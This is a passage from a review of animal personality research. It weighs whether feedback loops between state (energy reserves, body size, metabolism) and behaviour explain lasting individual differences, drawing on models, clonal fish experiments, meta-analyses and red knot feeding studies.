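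Resistance to disease may sustain the feedback in the same way as safety from predators. Sih and colleagues describe a suggestion that well-fed animals have more effective immune systems, so they can be active and bold even though this exposes them to more parasites. Their activity then brings in the food that maintains their immunity.

### Experience

Doing something once can also make it easier for an animal to do again. *Evolutionary emergence of responsive and unresponsive personalities* (Wolf, van Doorn and Weissing, 2008) used this to explain why some animals pay attention to changes in their surroundings while others follow routines. For example, some rats and mice learn a fixed route through a maze and do badly when the maze changes, while others notice the changes and adjust.

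In the model by Wolf and colleagues, the state is an animal's experience of being responsive, which means checking current conditions and acting on them. Checking takes time or energy. Wolf and colleagues used competition to explain why both responsive and unresponsive animals exist, because information about a good place to feed is worth less when many others have it too.

Suppose a flock splits between two patches each day. One patch has three times as much food as the other, and each is equally likely to be the better one. Birds that do not check which patch is better divide evenly between the two. If no bird checks, each bird in the better patch gets 6 units of food and each bird in the poorer patch gets 2, so the average is 4. A single bird that checks always gets 6, so it gains an average of 2 units by checking.

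As more birds check, they crowd into the better patch. When a quarter of the flock checks, birds there get 4.8 units, birds in the other patch get about 2.7, and the benefit of checking falls to about 1.1. When half the flock checks, both patches are equally good and checking has no benefit. If a bird loses about 1.1 units by checking, the flock should therefore settle with a quarter of its birds responsive. With the values Wolf and colleagues used in their patch-choice example, 32% of the birds were responsive.

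Competition explains why both kinds exist but not why the same birds check every time, since a different quarter of the flock could do it each day. Wolf and colleagues therefore added to their model a second occasion on which animals could be responsive, and made it slightly easier for those that had been responsive on the first. They showed mathematically that even the smallest such advantage makes the experienced animals more likely to be responsive again. In their example, a very small advantage divided the animals almost completely into those responsive both times and those that never were.

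Such a small advantage can have a large effect because only a limited number of animals can benefit from being responsive. The benefit of checking falls as more animals do it, until it is worthwhile only for those that find it slightly easier. The experienced animals are therefore the ones that check. In the general equations, by contrast, a weak positive feedback loop can only slow the loss of differences between animals.

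The experience also has to last until the next occasion. If animals forget everything in between, the practised ones lose their advantage and the model no longer predicts consistency. When the experience does last, the model is one of the more complete explanations of personality, because it explains both why animals keep differing from one another, through competition, and why each behaves consistently over time, through practice.

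Responsiveness can also create correlations between otherwise unrelated behaviours. In one version of the model, animals chose a patch and later competed for a resource whose value varied. The responsive ones adjusted to both situations, so on any given occasion they all made the same pair of choices. An observer would see a link between where the animals fed and how aggressive they were, but its strength and direction would depend on current conditions.

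### Fights, hormones, parasites and social roles

Theorists have worked out several other loops in less detail, often only as verbal arguments. One of the more plausible involves fighting. Animals that have just won a fight are more likely to start another, and if starting a fight improves the chance of winning it, success and aggression will reinforce each other. Wolf cites a survey across several groups of animals in which a previous win almost doubled the chance of winning the next contest and a previous loss cut it to less than a fifth, even against a different opponent. An animal that would otherwise have an even chance would therefore win less than one time in ten after a loss.

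These effects can arise without any change inside the animal. Opponents may use past results as a convention for settling disputes without injury, giving way to known winners and challenging known losers. A winner's reputation would then be part of its extrinsic state. The loop requires rivals to observe or remember earlier fights, and it can last only as long as the effect of a win or loss. Sih and colleagues note that the loop would probably differ in strength between winners and losers.

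The arguments about hormones and metabolism mostly predict positive feedback. High insulin makes an animal feel hungrier, so it overeats, gains weight and produces more insulin. An animal with a large gut and liver can process more food and needs more to maintain those organs, which favours behaviour that brings in more food.

Growth may work in a similar way. Wolf describes a proposal that changing growth rate is harmful, because animals that speed up their growth later can suffer more disease or die sooner. A fast-growing animal should then keep growing fast and keep taking the risks needed to get enough food. The argument depends on this harm, because otherwise the animal could slow its growth when food became dangerous to collect.

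Parasites can produce positive feedback in which the animal in worse condition is the bolder one. An infected animal needs more energy, so it forages more boldly and meets more parasites. If the argument about immunity is right, animals with good defences should be the bold ones instead. Finding that bold animals have more parasites would not distinguish between the two explanations, because boldness increases exposure in both. Pollutants could have a similar effect if exposure shortens an animal's life and so favours risk-taking, but the feedback becomes negative if the pollutant makes the animal less active and therefore less exposed.

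Social roles can be self-reinforcing too. A bird that searches for food while others exploit its finds gets better at searching, which makes searching more worthwhile. Aggression may also provoke aggression in a neighbour, which may provoke more in turn. This loop would make the two neighbours alike, so any lasting differences would be between pairs, not within them.

### State and behaviour that evolve together

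Feedback can also operate over generations. In a 2012 model by Wolf and McNamara, summarised by Sih and colleagues, both a behaviour and a state can evolve. An animal benefits more from the behaviour when it is rare, the state affects how large that benefit is, and higher levels of the state have drawbacks.

Metabolism could sustain the feedback with aggression. Suppose that maintaining a powerful metabolism reduces an animal's number of offspring by 0.1, but having one increases it by 0.3 multiplied by the share of contests in which the animal fights. A powerful metabolism then benefits only animals that fight in more than a third of their contests. If competition already maintains some aggressive animals and some peaceful ones, selection will favour a powerful metabolism in the aggressive ones and an economical one in the rest. Fighting then becomes even more worthwhile for animals with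 a powerful metabolism and less worthwhile for the others.

The model predicts that metabolism and aggression will become correlated across the population, but the link may be genetic. In that case, changing one animal's metabolism for a week might not alter its aggression. Dingemanse and Wolf point out that most theories of state and personality don't specify whether the link comes from individuals adjusting their behaviour or from genes.

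### Several loops in one animal

Real animals can be hungry, strong and close to breeding at the same time. Sih and colleagues illustrate how such states combine using body size, in which they include energy reserves. Bold foraging makes an animal larger. A larger animal is less likely to starve and has more to lose, and both make it more cautious. Size can also affect how well an animal escapes predators, but the direction depends on the species. Larger jumping spiders escape better, which gives them a reason to be bold. Larger blackcaps (a small songbird) escape less well, so all three effects favour caution and the feedback should be negative.

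The outcome for the spiders depends on which effects are stronger, and we can compare them roughly using the vole's decision rule. Suppose that a meal is worth 0.05 offspring to a large animal that can expect 1.5 offspring, and 0.10 to a small animal that can expect 1. The large animal should accept a risk of death of up to 3.2%, and the small one up to 9.1%. If both are equally easy to catch, only the small animal will feed in some places, and it will catch up.

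The feedback can be positive only if the large animal is at least 2.8 times as hard to catch as the small one, because that is the ratio between the two limits. If it is four times as hard to catch, only the large animal will feed where the small animal's risk is between about 9% and 13%, and the gap will grow. Both will feed in safer places, and neither will feed in more dangerous ones.

A food shortage can reverse this result. If hunger raises the value of a meal to 0.30 for the small animal but only to 0.06 for the large one, the small animal should accept a risk of up to 23%. The large animal would have to be six times as hard to catch to be bolder. If it is only four times as hard to catch, it will stay hidden in some places where the small one feeds, and their sizes will converge.

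Predators can also stop a positive loop directly. In cannibalistic species, individuals with larger mouths eat more of their own kind, grow faster and become still better at cannibalism. Sih and colleagues report that predators preferentially attack these cannibals, which then become less active and meet fewer victims, so the loop no longer increases the difference in size.

The opposing effects can occur within a single meal. In sticklebacks, according to *State-behaviour feedbacks between boldness and food intake shape escape responses in fish*, bolder fish may react better to a predator and recover faster, but they also tend to eat more, which counteracts this advantage. Safety can in principle outweigh hunger and assets, but it may not do so in most species. *Poor nutritional condition promotes high-risk behaviours*, a meta-analysis by Moran, Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues (2021), found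 that overall, animals in poor nutritional condition take more risks.

Stamps and Biro also note that many of the same models predict either convergence or divergence, depending on what they assume about other variables. To predict the sign of the feedback in a real population, a biologist needs to know how food and predators change the value of a meal, the danger of getting it and the animal's future prospects. Even then, the prediction may hold for only one season, because a hard winter or a new predator can change all three.

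## The case that state and feedback explain little of animal personality

Feedback could make animals differ in many ways, but it may not be the usual reason they do. Sceptics can point to several other causes that produce lasting differences without feedback. Biologists who measure state and behaviour in the same animals also usually find only a weak relationship between the two.

### Lasting differences without feedback

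The simplest alternative explanation is inheritance. A great tit with genes for fast exploration will tend to explore faster than its neighbours all its life, whether or not it ate well this week. Inheritance alone does not explain why natural selection has not removed all but the best genes. Laskowski and colleagues review field studies of great tits, Siberian chipmunks, red squirrels and bighorn sheep in which selection on behaviour varied from year to year. If the best behaviour changes faster than a population can evolve, no single type takes over. Selection may also favour whichever type is rarer, but there is little evidence for this. In fruit flies, rare types survived better only when the flies were crowded or badly fed, and researchers found no similar benefit in foraging geese.

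Genes can also link state to behaviour when neither affects the other. For example, one gene may make an animal both grow fast and take risks. Laskowski and colleagues cite Atlantic salmon genetically modified to grow faster, which were more likely to feed near predators. But a fast-growing fish may also be hungrier, in which case its state would be causing the behaviour.

Early life can create the same kind of link. *Associations between metabolic rate and personality in a free-living small mammal* reports that individuals born later in the breeding season explored more and had higher resting metabolic rates. In standardised units, the effect of birth date was 0.365 on exploration and 0.240 on metabolic rate. Birth date alone would therefore produce a correlation of about 0.09 (0.365 × 0.240) between the two. The researchers found no significant direct link between metabolism and behaviour.

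Even where state does cause behaviour, the state may last without any feedback, as the adult size of dung beetles does.

Animals may also be consistent because others are watching. Dingemanse and Wolf describe several models in which this happens without differences in state. One uses the hawk–dove game, in which two animals compete for a resource and each either fights (hawk) or avoids fighting (dove). Suppose the resource adds 2 offspring and an injury subtracts 4. Two doves share the resource and get 1 each. A hawk that meets a dove gets 2, and the dove gets nothing. Two hawks have an even chance of winning 2 or losing 4, so each gets −1 on average. With these values, the population settles at half hawk and half dove, and it makes no difference whether every animal fights half the time or half the animals always fight and the rest never do.

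Now suppose that some animals watch their rivals' earlier fights. They should give way to a rival that fights more than half the time and attack one that fights less often. A rival that fights 60% of the time gets 1.6 on average against a watcher that gives way, but would get 2 if it always fought. A rival that fights 40% of the time loses 0.4 on average against a watcher that attacks, but would lose nothing if it never fought. Both do better by becoming consistent. The population ends up as a mixture of watchers, constant hawks and constant doves. The hawks do not take over, because they injure each other when they become common.

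Trust can work similarly. An animal can gain from checking on its partners only if they vary in reliability, and once some animals check, selection favours partners at the two extremes of reliability. In another model, animals advertise their fighting ability with an ornament that is not always accurate. The population evolves two, three or four types, and animals of equal fighting ability can differ in the ornaments they grow and how readily they attack.

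A supporter of the state theory could answer that an animal's reputation as a fighter is an extrinsic state, which its own fights maintain. The broad definition of state allows this answer but makes the theory harder to test. If reputation, information and the behaviour of neighbours all count as state, a theorist can redescribe almost any lasting difference as one of state. The sceptical case is strongest against the narrower claim that most personality comes from energy reserves, size, hormones and metabolism.

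### Fish with the same genes

Biologists can study clones to remove most inherited differences between animals and see which differences remain. The Amazon molly, a small freshwater fish, is well suited to this because the species is all female, mothers give birth to genetic copies of themselves, and the young need no care.

In *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017) separated some mollies on the day of birth and kept others in groups of four for 7 or 28 days before separating them. All the fish had plenty of food, and their water was the same temperature. At seven weeks, they put each fish in an open tank four times and measured how far it swam in five minutes. They withheld food on the mornings of the tests so that the fish would be about equally hungry.

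Differences between individuals accounted for about 30% of the variation in distance, even among fish separated since birth. That is not far below the 37% average across animal species. Living in a group made no detectable difference to the amount of individuality, which counts against social roles as its source in these fish. Other near-identical animals also develop individual habits. *Reproductive individuality of clonal fish raised in near-identical environments* mentions fruit flies that differ in whether they tend to turn left or right, and related findings in inbred mice and pea aphids.

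To find out when the differences begin, Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022), in *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, photographed 26 mollies every three seconds during the day for their first 70 days. On the first day, the repeatability of swimming speed from hour to hour was already 0.65. Feedback between state and swimming could have had only hours to act by that point, so the initial differences probably arose before birth, through the mother or chance events in development. The researchers could not rule out different experiences in the short time between birth and the move to the tanks. Fish that swam fast in the first week also tended to swim fast in the tenth.

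The same experiment also provides the best evidence for feedback in these fish. Their differences in swimming speed widened gradually over the ten weeks, which the researchers regard as a sign of positive feedback. But something set before birth might also make the fish diverge gradually, without any feedback.

The researchers looked for a state that could be causing the divergence and did not find one. Some fish were consistently larger than others, with a repeatability of 0.57, but body size and growth explained less than 1% of the variation in behaviour. No fish grew consistently faster than the rest. Dingemanse and Wolf point out that if differences in growth cause differences in risky feeding, the behavioural differences should disappear when growth rates are alike, but the mollies kept diverging. This is only a partial test, because swimming around a safe tank with a regular supply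 of food involves little risk.

In *Born This Way*, Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026) followed 107 cloned mollies from 13 mothers for four weeks, and gave about half of them water from a tank containing a predatory fish. These mollies swam more slowly and stayed closer to their refuge, but they differed from one another as much as the mollies in safe water did. If a feedback loop involving danger were producing these differences, the threat should have changed their size.

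The mother's identity accounted for 66% of the variation in swimming speed, compared with 6% for differences between fish from the same mother. For use of the refuge, the mother's identity accounted for 2% and differences between fish from the same mother for 27%. The 2022 experiment had found no effect of the mother, but it included only eight mothers. The mothers in the newer experiment were themselves clones kept under similar conditions, and their own swimming speed did not predict their offspring's. Gallagher and colleagues suggest that the mothers may have passed on different amounts of nutrients or hormones, or chemical changes that affect how genes work.

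Repeatability rose as these fish grew older. Feedback could cause this by increasing the differences among fish, but repeatability also rises if those differences stay the same and each fish becomes more consistent. Gallagher and colleagues found that the variance among individuals in swimming speed did not grow, and that each fish's use of the refuge became much more predictable after the first week. This is weaker evidence for feedback than the 2022 experiment, in which the differences among fish did grow.

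These experiments do not rule out feedback. Bierbach and colleagues suggest that tiny differences in temperature, smell or the position of food could start a positive feedback loop, and no laboratory can make two tanks exactly alike. The fish were also well fed and never in real danger, so loops that depend on starvation or predators had little chance to operate. The experiments show that personality can arise without those loops, but they do not measure how much the loops contribute to personality in the wild.

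### How much state and behaviour share

The most direct measure of state's contribution to personality comes from a 2018 meta-analysis by Niemelä and Dingemanse, which Laskowski and colleagues discuss in their review. It covered intrinsic states, including metabolic rate, hormone levels, body condition and body size. Aggressive, bold, exploratory and active animals tended to have higher metabolic rates and hormone levels and to be heavier or larger, but state and behaviour shared only about 5% of their variation among individuals.

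Niemelä and Dingemanse also found that only 22% of the studies that claimed to estimate associations between individuals' state and behaviour had actually done so. Doing so takes repeated measurements of the same animals, because a simple correlation mixes the among-individual and within-individual correlations. If R_s and R_b are the repeatabilities of state and behaviour, the simple correlation is

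r = r_among · √(R_s · R_b) + r_within · √((1 − R_s)(1 − R_b))

Suppose animals with higher average reserves tend to be bolder (among-individual correlation 0.5), but each animal is bolder on days when its own reserves are low (within-individual correlation −0.3). If the repeatabilities are 0.5 for reserves and 0.37 for boldness, the overall correlation is 0.215 − 0.168, or about 0.05. A researcher who measured each animal once would conclude that reserves hardly matter. If the among-individual correlation were 0, the same researcher would find a correlation of −0.17 and might mistake a daily effect of hunger for personality.

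Squaring the correlation between state and behaviour gives the share of variance in behaviour that the best straight-line prediction from state explains. A share of 5% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22.

That correlation is too weak to predict well how an individual will behave. If both traits follow bell curves and a biologist picks two animals at random, the one with the higher average state will be bolder on average about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In a population of sticklebacks whose average numbers of bites have a standard deviation of 5, correcting for state would reduce the standard deviation only to about 4.9. Because lasting differences make up only about 37% of all variation in behaviour, the 5% of them that state explains is roughly 2% of the total.

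The correlation is not unusually weak for ecology, though. Rota (2026) combined more than a thousand estimates of how strongly animals' traits are related to ecological responses and found an average correlation of 0.26, ignoring direction, which corresponds to about 7% shared variation. A shared variation of 5% is consistent with state being one of many influences on personality, but not with it being the main source.

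Holtmann, Lagisz and Nakagawa (2017), in *Metabolic rates, and not hormone levels, are a likely mediator*, reasoned that a state that causes lasting differences in behaviour should be at least as repeatable as the behaviour. In birds, metabolic rate and behaviour had moderate to high repeatability, but hormone levels had low repeatability, which makes hormones a poor candidate for a state that feedback keeps stable. However, hormone levels during stress were more repeatable than baseline levels, so the result depends partly on when researchers take samples.

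Metabolic rate is stable enough to pass this test, but a state can be stable without affecting behaviour. Mathot, Dingemanse and Nakagawa (2019), in *The covariance between metabolic rate and behaviour varies across behaviours*, combined more than 70 studies of over 8,000 animals to see whether metabolic rate and behaviour are related. According to Laskowski and colleagues' review, they found stronger positive relationships for behaviours that are likely to bring in or use up energy. The theory would predict this pattern, and it is the most favourable result for state-based explanations in the three meta-analyses. Even so, Laskowski and colleagues describe the link between metabolism and behaviour as modest at best.

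More recent studies of single species also found weak links. *Evolutionary relationships between metabolism and behaviour require genetic correlations* reports that, in 797 fish, resting metabolic rate had a correlation of 0.18 with distance swum and 0.08 with leaving a shelter, which correspond to about 3% and less than 1% of the variation. Simple correlations like these can understate the link between individuals' averages. If the repeatabilities were again 0.5 and 0.37, and daily changes in metabolism and behaviour were unrelated, a simple correlation of 0.18 would imply a correlation of 0.42 among individuals, or nearly 18% of the variation among them.

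*Metabolic rate does not explain performance on a short-term memory task* reports that metabolic rate did not explain boldness or fear of new objects in young chickens. But neither trait was repeatable between tests before and after the memory task, so the chickens may have had little lasting personality to explain.

Assets are harder to measure than weight or metabolism. Under the related pace-of-life syndrome hypothesis, animals that put more into breeding now than into living longer should also be bolder, more active and more aggressive. Laskowski and colleagues cite two meta-analyses in which correlations between behaviour and such life-history traits were generally not in the predicted direction. They caution that most studies compared individuals, whereas the hypothesis concerns trade-offs between genetic types. The few genetic studies have conflicting results. In one species of cricket,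 genetically more exploratory animals had shorter lives, as predicted, but genetically more aggressive ones lived longer.

### Whether 5% is too low

Niemelä and Dingemanse suggested four explanations for their result. Theories based on intrinsic states may not explain much individual variation. Researchers may have missed non-linear effects or the effects of several states together. Causes other than intrinsic states may be important. Or the studies may have been poor tests of the theory.

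Several states together can explain more of the variation in behaviour than one state can, but probably less than the sum of their separate shares. Five unrelated states that each share 5% of the variation with behaviour would together share 25%. But real states overlap, because large animals also tend to be heavy and burn more energy. If each pair of states has a correlation of 0.3, k states together share k × 0.05/(1 + 0.3(k − 1)) of the variation. That is 11% for five states, and it stays below 17% however many states researchers measure.

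A better defence of the state-dependent explanation is that two states with opposite effects can hide each other's influence. Suppose that strength makes animals bolder and assets make them more cautious, with effects of equal size (0.6 in standardised units), and that strong animals usually have more assets, with a correlation of 0.8. Each state alone then accounts for only 1.4% of the variation in boldness, but the two together account for 14%. This could well happen in species such as the jumping spiders, whose size brings both safety and assets. Researchers would have to measure both states in the same animals to detect it.

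Non-linear effects can also hide a link between state and behaviour, but only some kinds can hide a strong one. Many of the models predict a threshold, so suppose that every animal above a certain state is bold and every animal below it is shy. If states follow a bell curve and the threshold is in the middle, the ordinary correlation still captures 64% of the variation in boldness. If only the top 10% of animals are bold, it captures 34%. The figure would fall to about 5% only if nearly all the animals were on the same side of the threshold.

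A correlation can miss an effect of state that changes direction. Very lean animals might be bold because they are starving, and very strong ones because they are safe, while those in between are shy. The correlation between state and boldness could then be zero even if state determined boldness completely. Researchers could look for this pattern by fitting curves as well as straight lines to data they already have.

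Extrinsic states could account for some of the missing variation, since the 2018 meta-analysis did not include them. The evidence on social life is mixed so far. Laskowski and colleagues' review describes sticklebacks that developed consistent foraging differences only when those differences helped them avoid competition, and crickets that differed more in aggression after social contact. But perhaps more studies found that familiarity had no effect, and company made individuals more alike in some fish and birds. Journals have also retracted several papers on social spiders that tested whether repeated contact makes individuals differ more.

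It is harder to say how much poor tests contribute to the low estimate. Standard tests, such as releasing an animal into an empty arena, do not always predict what it does in the wild, and a well-fed animal in a safe arena may have no reason to act on its reserves. Mathot and colleagues' stronger results for behaviours that involve energy suggest that the choice of behaviour matters. Mixing averages with daily changes is a less convincing explanation for the 5%, because Niemelä and Dingemanse's estimate concerns variation among individuals. An average across species could still be too low if positive links in some species cancelled negative links in others, as the theory allows.

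All of this bears more directly on how much of personality state explains than on whether feedback exists. A strong negative feedback loop can leave almost no correlation between state and behaviour across individuals. Hungry voles take risks and soon recover their reserves, so over a season all the voles have similar average reserves and similar average boldness. A biologist who compares these averages will find almost no link between reserves and boldness, even though each vole's reserves affect its behaviour every day. Moran and colleagues found that poorly nourished animals take more risks, which would fit such a loop.

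A positive loop should be easier to see. Apart from chance, behaviour in Sih and colleagues' pair of equations depends only on state, so individuals' average states and average behaviours would be perfectly correlated. Other things also influence real animals' behaviour, but if positive feedback produced most of their personality, the correlation should still be strong. The weak correlations are therefore evidence against strong positive loops through the states that biologists usually measure. A positive loop could still run through a state they rarely measure, such as skill. It could also have run early in life and left a lasting habit, in which case measuring the adult's reserves or metabolism would reveal little about how the habit began.

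## What happens when animals' state is altered experimentally

A correlation between state and behaviour could arise because state changes behaviour, behaviour changes state, or something else changes both. Experiments can separate these possibilities. If a biologist fattens a randomly chosen half of a group of voles, their extra fat cannot be a result of their boldness, so a later difference in boldness between the two halves probably comes from the feeding. To test for feedback, the biologist also has to find out whether the change in boldness alters the voles' fat in turn, which few experiments do.

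### What a full test needs

Sih and colleagues advise researchers to begin with a state that is about as stable as the behaviour they want to explain. Lifelong differences in boldness are more likely to depend on body form or a settled social role than on the company an animal has that day. The researchers then alter the state, perhaps by changing the animals' energy reserves or number of parasites, and measure both state and behaviour repeatedly. The altered animals should stay changed if the feedback is positive, and return to their earlier state and behaviour if it is negative.

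This rule needs a qualification, because labile states also fade without feedback. In the extended equations, each step multiplies an animal's distance from the average by 1 − d + L, where d is the decay and L is the strength of the feedback. If d is 0.10 and each step is a day, an altered animal retains 93% of the change a week after the experiment when L is +0.09, 48% when there is no feedback, and 23% when L is −0.09. The animal moves back towards normal in all three cases, so a return does not prove negative feedback. To identify negative feedback, the researcher has to know how fast the animal would return without any feedback.

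Researchers could test this by giving some of the altered animals a fixed ration while the rest find their own food. Bold animals on a fixed ration get no more food than shy ones, so most of the fading in that group must be decay.

Feeding experiments often keep all the animals on set rations so that the well-fed and poorly fed groups stay different. Such experiments can show that state affects behaviour. But set rations largely prevent behaviour from affecting state, so the experiments can't show how feedback between the two would develop without that restriction.

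### Signs of a loop in repeated measurements

Feedback should also be detectable in how animals change over time. Under positive feedback, the animals' trajectories diverge, and starting values correlate positively with slopes. Under negative feedback, the trajectories converge and the correlation is negative.

The slopes for state and behaviour should also be correlated, because the animals whose state changes most should also change their behaviour most. Sih and colleagues expect this correlation under both positive and negative feedback, so it suggests a feedback loop but does not show which kind.

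The within-individual correlation adds a further clue. If each animal becomes bolder as its own state rises, state has a positive effect on behaviour, and if it becomes shyer, the effect is negative. This holds whether the fan is opening or closing. A researcher can therefore combine the two signs to work out the direction of both effects:

| Effect of state on behaviour | Effect of behaviour on state | Differences between animals | Correlation within each animal |
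|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | grow | positive |
| negative | negative | grow | negative |
| positive | negative | shrink | positive |
| negative | positive | shrink | negative |

These signs last only while the feedback loop is still changing the animals' state and behaviour. Once the animals reach a limit, the two stop changing together, and the within-individual correlation falls to zero. A stable among-individual correlation takes its place. A researcher who started measuring then might find that the bold animals were all in good condition but could not tell how they got that way.

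The shape of the fan does not measure the two effects, so Sih and colleagues recommend structural equation models, which fit both equations to the data at once. Montalcini and colleagues prefer a newer version that treats state and behaviour as changing continuously. This version can handle measurements taken at uneven intervals, allows comparisons between a study that measured animals daily and one that measured them weekly, and can estimate a separate feedback loop for each animal. Montalcini and colleagues acknowledge that its conclusions about cause depend on how accurately the model describes reality.

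Separate estimates matter because animals in one group may have opposite feedback loops. Montalcini and colleagues give the example of laying hens with breastbone damage, which perching can worsen. Some injured hens might perch more to avoid dominant birds and injure themselves further, while others might perch less because of the pain, and so heal. The flock's average could then show no feedback.

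### Why correcting for state can hide the effect

Biologists who study personality often treat body size and hunger as nuisance variables and correct their results for them. Sih and colleagues advise against this because the correction can remove differences that feedback has produced. If repeatability is 0.37 and size accounts for half of the variance among individuals, correcting for size lowers repeatability to 0.23. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that these animals have little personality, because the correction removed the part that depends on size.

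Sih and colleagues give the same warning about standardising animals' social surroundings. Housing every fish alone makes them easier to compare but also stops any feedback loop that depends on rivals or companions.

Näslund and Johnsson (2016) point out in *State-dependent behavior and alternative behavioral strategies in brown trout* that ignoring state can also mislead researchers. A fish that is starving in one test and well fed in the next may seem to have no consistent behaviour. Fish from rich and poor stretches of a stream may seem to have different personalities when they differ only in how much food is available to them. The best solution is probably to measure state in every test and report the results both with and without correcting for it.

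### Changing how well animals are fed

Most experiments on state alter the animals' food. *Poor condition promotes high-risk behaviours but context-dependency is key*, the preprint of a 2021 meta-analysis by Moran, Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues, covers experiments that gave separate groups of animals better or worse diets and then tested their willingness to take risks. The team screened 5,453 records and left out domesticated animals and laboratory breeds. In the 126 studies that supplied usable data, animals in poor condition took about 26% more risks than animals in good condition (95% confidence interval 15% to 38%).

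This is good evidence that state affects behaviour, but the effect varies widely. Moran and colleagues estimate that a new result could plausibly lie anywhere between poorly fed animals taking 59% less risk than well-fed ones and taking almost four times as much. If the effects follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale that the team used, about a third of them go in the opposite direction to the average, with well-fed animals taking more risks, as we would expect where being stronger makes an animal safer.

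The size of the effect depended on the test. When animals had to feed under threat from a predator, those in poor condition scored more than twice as high as those in good condition. When they had to feed in an unfamiliar place, the difference was 43%. When the test measured how readily they left a refuge in an unfamiliar place, which many biologists use as a measure of boldness, the difference was only 3%, which is consistent with no real difference. Part of the overall effect may therefore be due to appetite, since a hungry animal is likely to eat more in any test that offers food.

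The average may also be too high. Moran and colleagues obtained some studies' results entirely from the original researchers because the publications did not report them. In those studies, the effect was only about 11% and not clearly different from zero. Researchers seem to have been more likely to publish large effects. However, the effect was larger in animals reared in the wild (38%) than in laboratories (14%), so laboratory work may understate how strongly wild animals respond.

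The meta-analysis covers only the effect of state on behaviour, which is its main limitation for the question of feedback. Moran and colleagues excluded experiments that gave the same animals different diets one after another. Their result implies negative feedback only if taking risks restores an animal's condition. That is a reasonable assumption for a wild animal that has to leave cover to eat, but the experiments in the meta-analysis did not test it.

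Laskowski and colleagues describe a similar result in Belding's ground squirrels, which tended to be less active and explore less when in better condition. A 2020 experiment by Sakai found the opposite pattern in the clonal gecko *Lepidodactylus lugubris*, where geckos reared on restricted diets took fewer risks than well-fed ones. Genetic differences probably don't explain this result, because the geckos were clones.

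The direction of the geckos' response fits a positive loop, in which strong animals feed boldly and stay strong. But the difference disappeared as they aged, whereas a strong positive loop should have preserved or widened it. If the geckos' rations did not depend on their behaviour, however, the loop could not have operated, because a bold gecko could not have obtained more food than a shy one.

Näslund and Johnsson tested whether recent feeding history matters as well as current hunger. They isolated 120 newly emerged brown trout and gave each a high or low ration for 12 days, then a high or low ration for another 23. They let all the fish eat their fill the day before testing, so that differences in behaviour would reflect longer-term reserves. Eighty-nine fish remained in the final groups.

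Fish that had gone from a high ration to a low one were 15–21% more active than the other groups, but fish on the same schedule varied so much that the evidence for an effect was weak. The researchers had expected the most activity from fish that had gone from a low ration to a high one, because these had growth to make up. Fish on a low ration in the second period tended to attack their mirror image more.

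Behaviour was more clearly related to body size than to recent feeding. Larger trout were more active and more aggressive, which Näslund and Johnsson interpret as a likely sign of positive feedback between size and dominance. The trout also fell into two clusters, one active and aggressive and the other passive. Strong feedback with a limit could produce such clusters, but it probably didn't do so during this experiment, because the fish lived alone on set rations and an aggressive one could not win a territory or get more food. Any such feedback would have had to occur in the stream before the fish were caught, and the clusters could equally have come from genes.

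Hunger had no detectable effect on boldness in a recent experiment with social spiders, a group in which new data are welcome after the retractions. In *Stability of short-term boldness personality under nutritional and disturbance stress*, Parthasarathy, Friedrich and Schneider (2026) divided 180 Indian social spiders into 18 colonies. They starved nine colonies for a week and fed the other nine as much as they would eat. They also prodded half of the spiders in each colony with a paintbrush, then tested boldness with a puff of air, which usually makes a spider huddle. They counted a spider as bold if it soon started moving again.

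Over three daily tests, neither starvation nor prodding changed the average time the spiders took to move. Repeatability was between 0.30 and 0.40 in all four treatment combinations, with no clear differences. Individual differences in boldness therefore did not depend on short-term hunger. The experiment is less informative about foraging. In an earlier study of the same species, hunger strongly affected whether spiders attacked prey, but boldness in the air-puff test did not predict attacks. This fits Moran and colleagues' finding that condition has the strongest effect when the test involves eating.

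### Red knots and their gizzards

The most thorough tests of a positive loop have used red knots, shorebirds that feed on mudflats. A knot swallows shellfish whole and crushes them in its gizzard, a muscular part of the stomach. The gizzard grows when the bird eats prey with a lot of shell and shrinks when it eats softer prey. A bird with a small gizzard can process little shell, so it needs prey with plenty of flesh. Such prey is scarce, so the bird may have to explore to find it. Eating this prey keeps the gizzard small, which completes the loop.

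Bijleveld, Massourakis and colleagues caught 23 knots and measured their gizzards with ultrasound (*Personality drives physiological adjustments and is not related to survival*, 2014). They later released each bird into an unfamiliar arena, seven metres square, with five trays to search for food, and recorded the share of time it spent searching. Birds with smaller gizzards at capture searched more (correlation −0.52). Searching was also highly repeatable (0.67).

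The researchers then used diet to change the size of the birds' gizzards. For at least three weeks, some birds ate whole mussels and the others ate only the flesh. The two groups then swapped diets, so each bird could be compared with itself. Gizzards were on average 4.6 grams heavier after the whole-mussel diet, but the birds' exploration did not detectably change. With so few birds, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

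Exploration remained consistent within individuals throughout, with a repeatability of 0.56. But once Bijleveld and colleagues controlled the diet, they found no clear evidence that individual birds kept consistently larger or smaller gizzards. They concluded that a knot's personality affects its diet and so determines the size of its gizzard, not the other way round. They did not rule out a feedback loop in young birds, or in the wild, where a knot with a small gizzard has to find suitable prey or go hungry.

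Their data on body weight show why among-individual and within-individual correlations need to be separated. Lighter birds explored more on average than heavier ones (the among-individual correlation was −0.84), but an individual bird did not explore more when it had lost weight (the within-individual correlation was 0.13 and not significant).

Mathot, Dekinga and Piersma (2017), in *An experimental test of state-behaviour feedbacks*, came closer to a full test because they examined both directions of the feedback between state and behaviour. They used diet to alter the gizzard mass of knots, then let the birds eat as much as they liked. Gizzard mass affected how much the birds ate in total. It also seemed to shift their choice of food in the direction that would sustain the feedback, but this effect was not statistically significant.

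When the birds could choose their food, the experimental differences in gizzard mass gradually disappeared. Individual knots had lasting food preferences that did not depend on their current gizzard mass, and these preferences outweighed the effect of the treatment. The team concluded that positive feedback plays at best a limited role in keeping knots' gizzards different. They also suggested that many models overestimate the importance of feedback because they leave out other influences on behaviour that can disrupt the loop.

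A small change to the equations shows what such preferences do. Let p be an animal's lasting tendency to behave in a certain way, whatever its state, so that

b(t) = h · s(t) + p

If feedback is weaker than decay, the animal's state settles at g · p/(d − L) and its behaviour at p · d/(d − L). Neither value depends on the animal's starting state, so an experimenter's intervention has no permanent effect. With a decay of 0.10 and a positive feedback of 0.05, a difference in state created by the experimenter shrinks to 36% of its original size after 20 steps.

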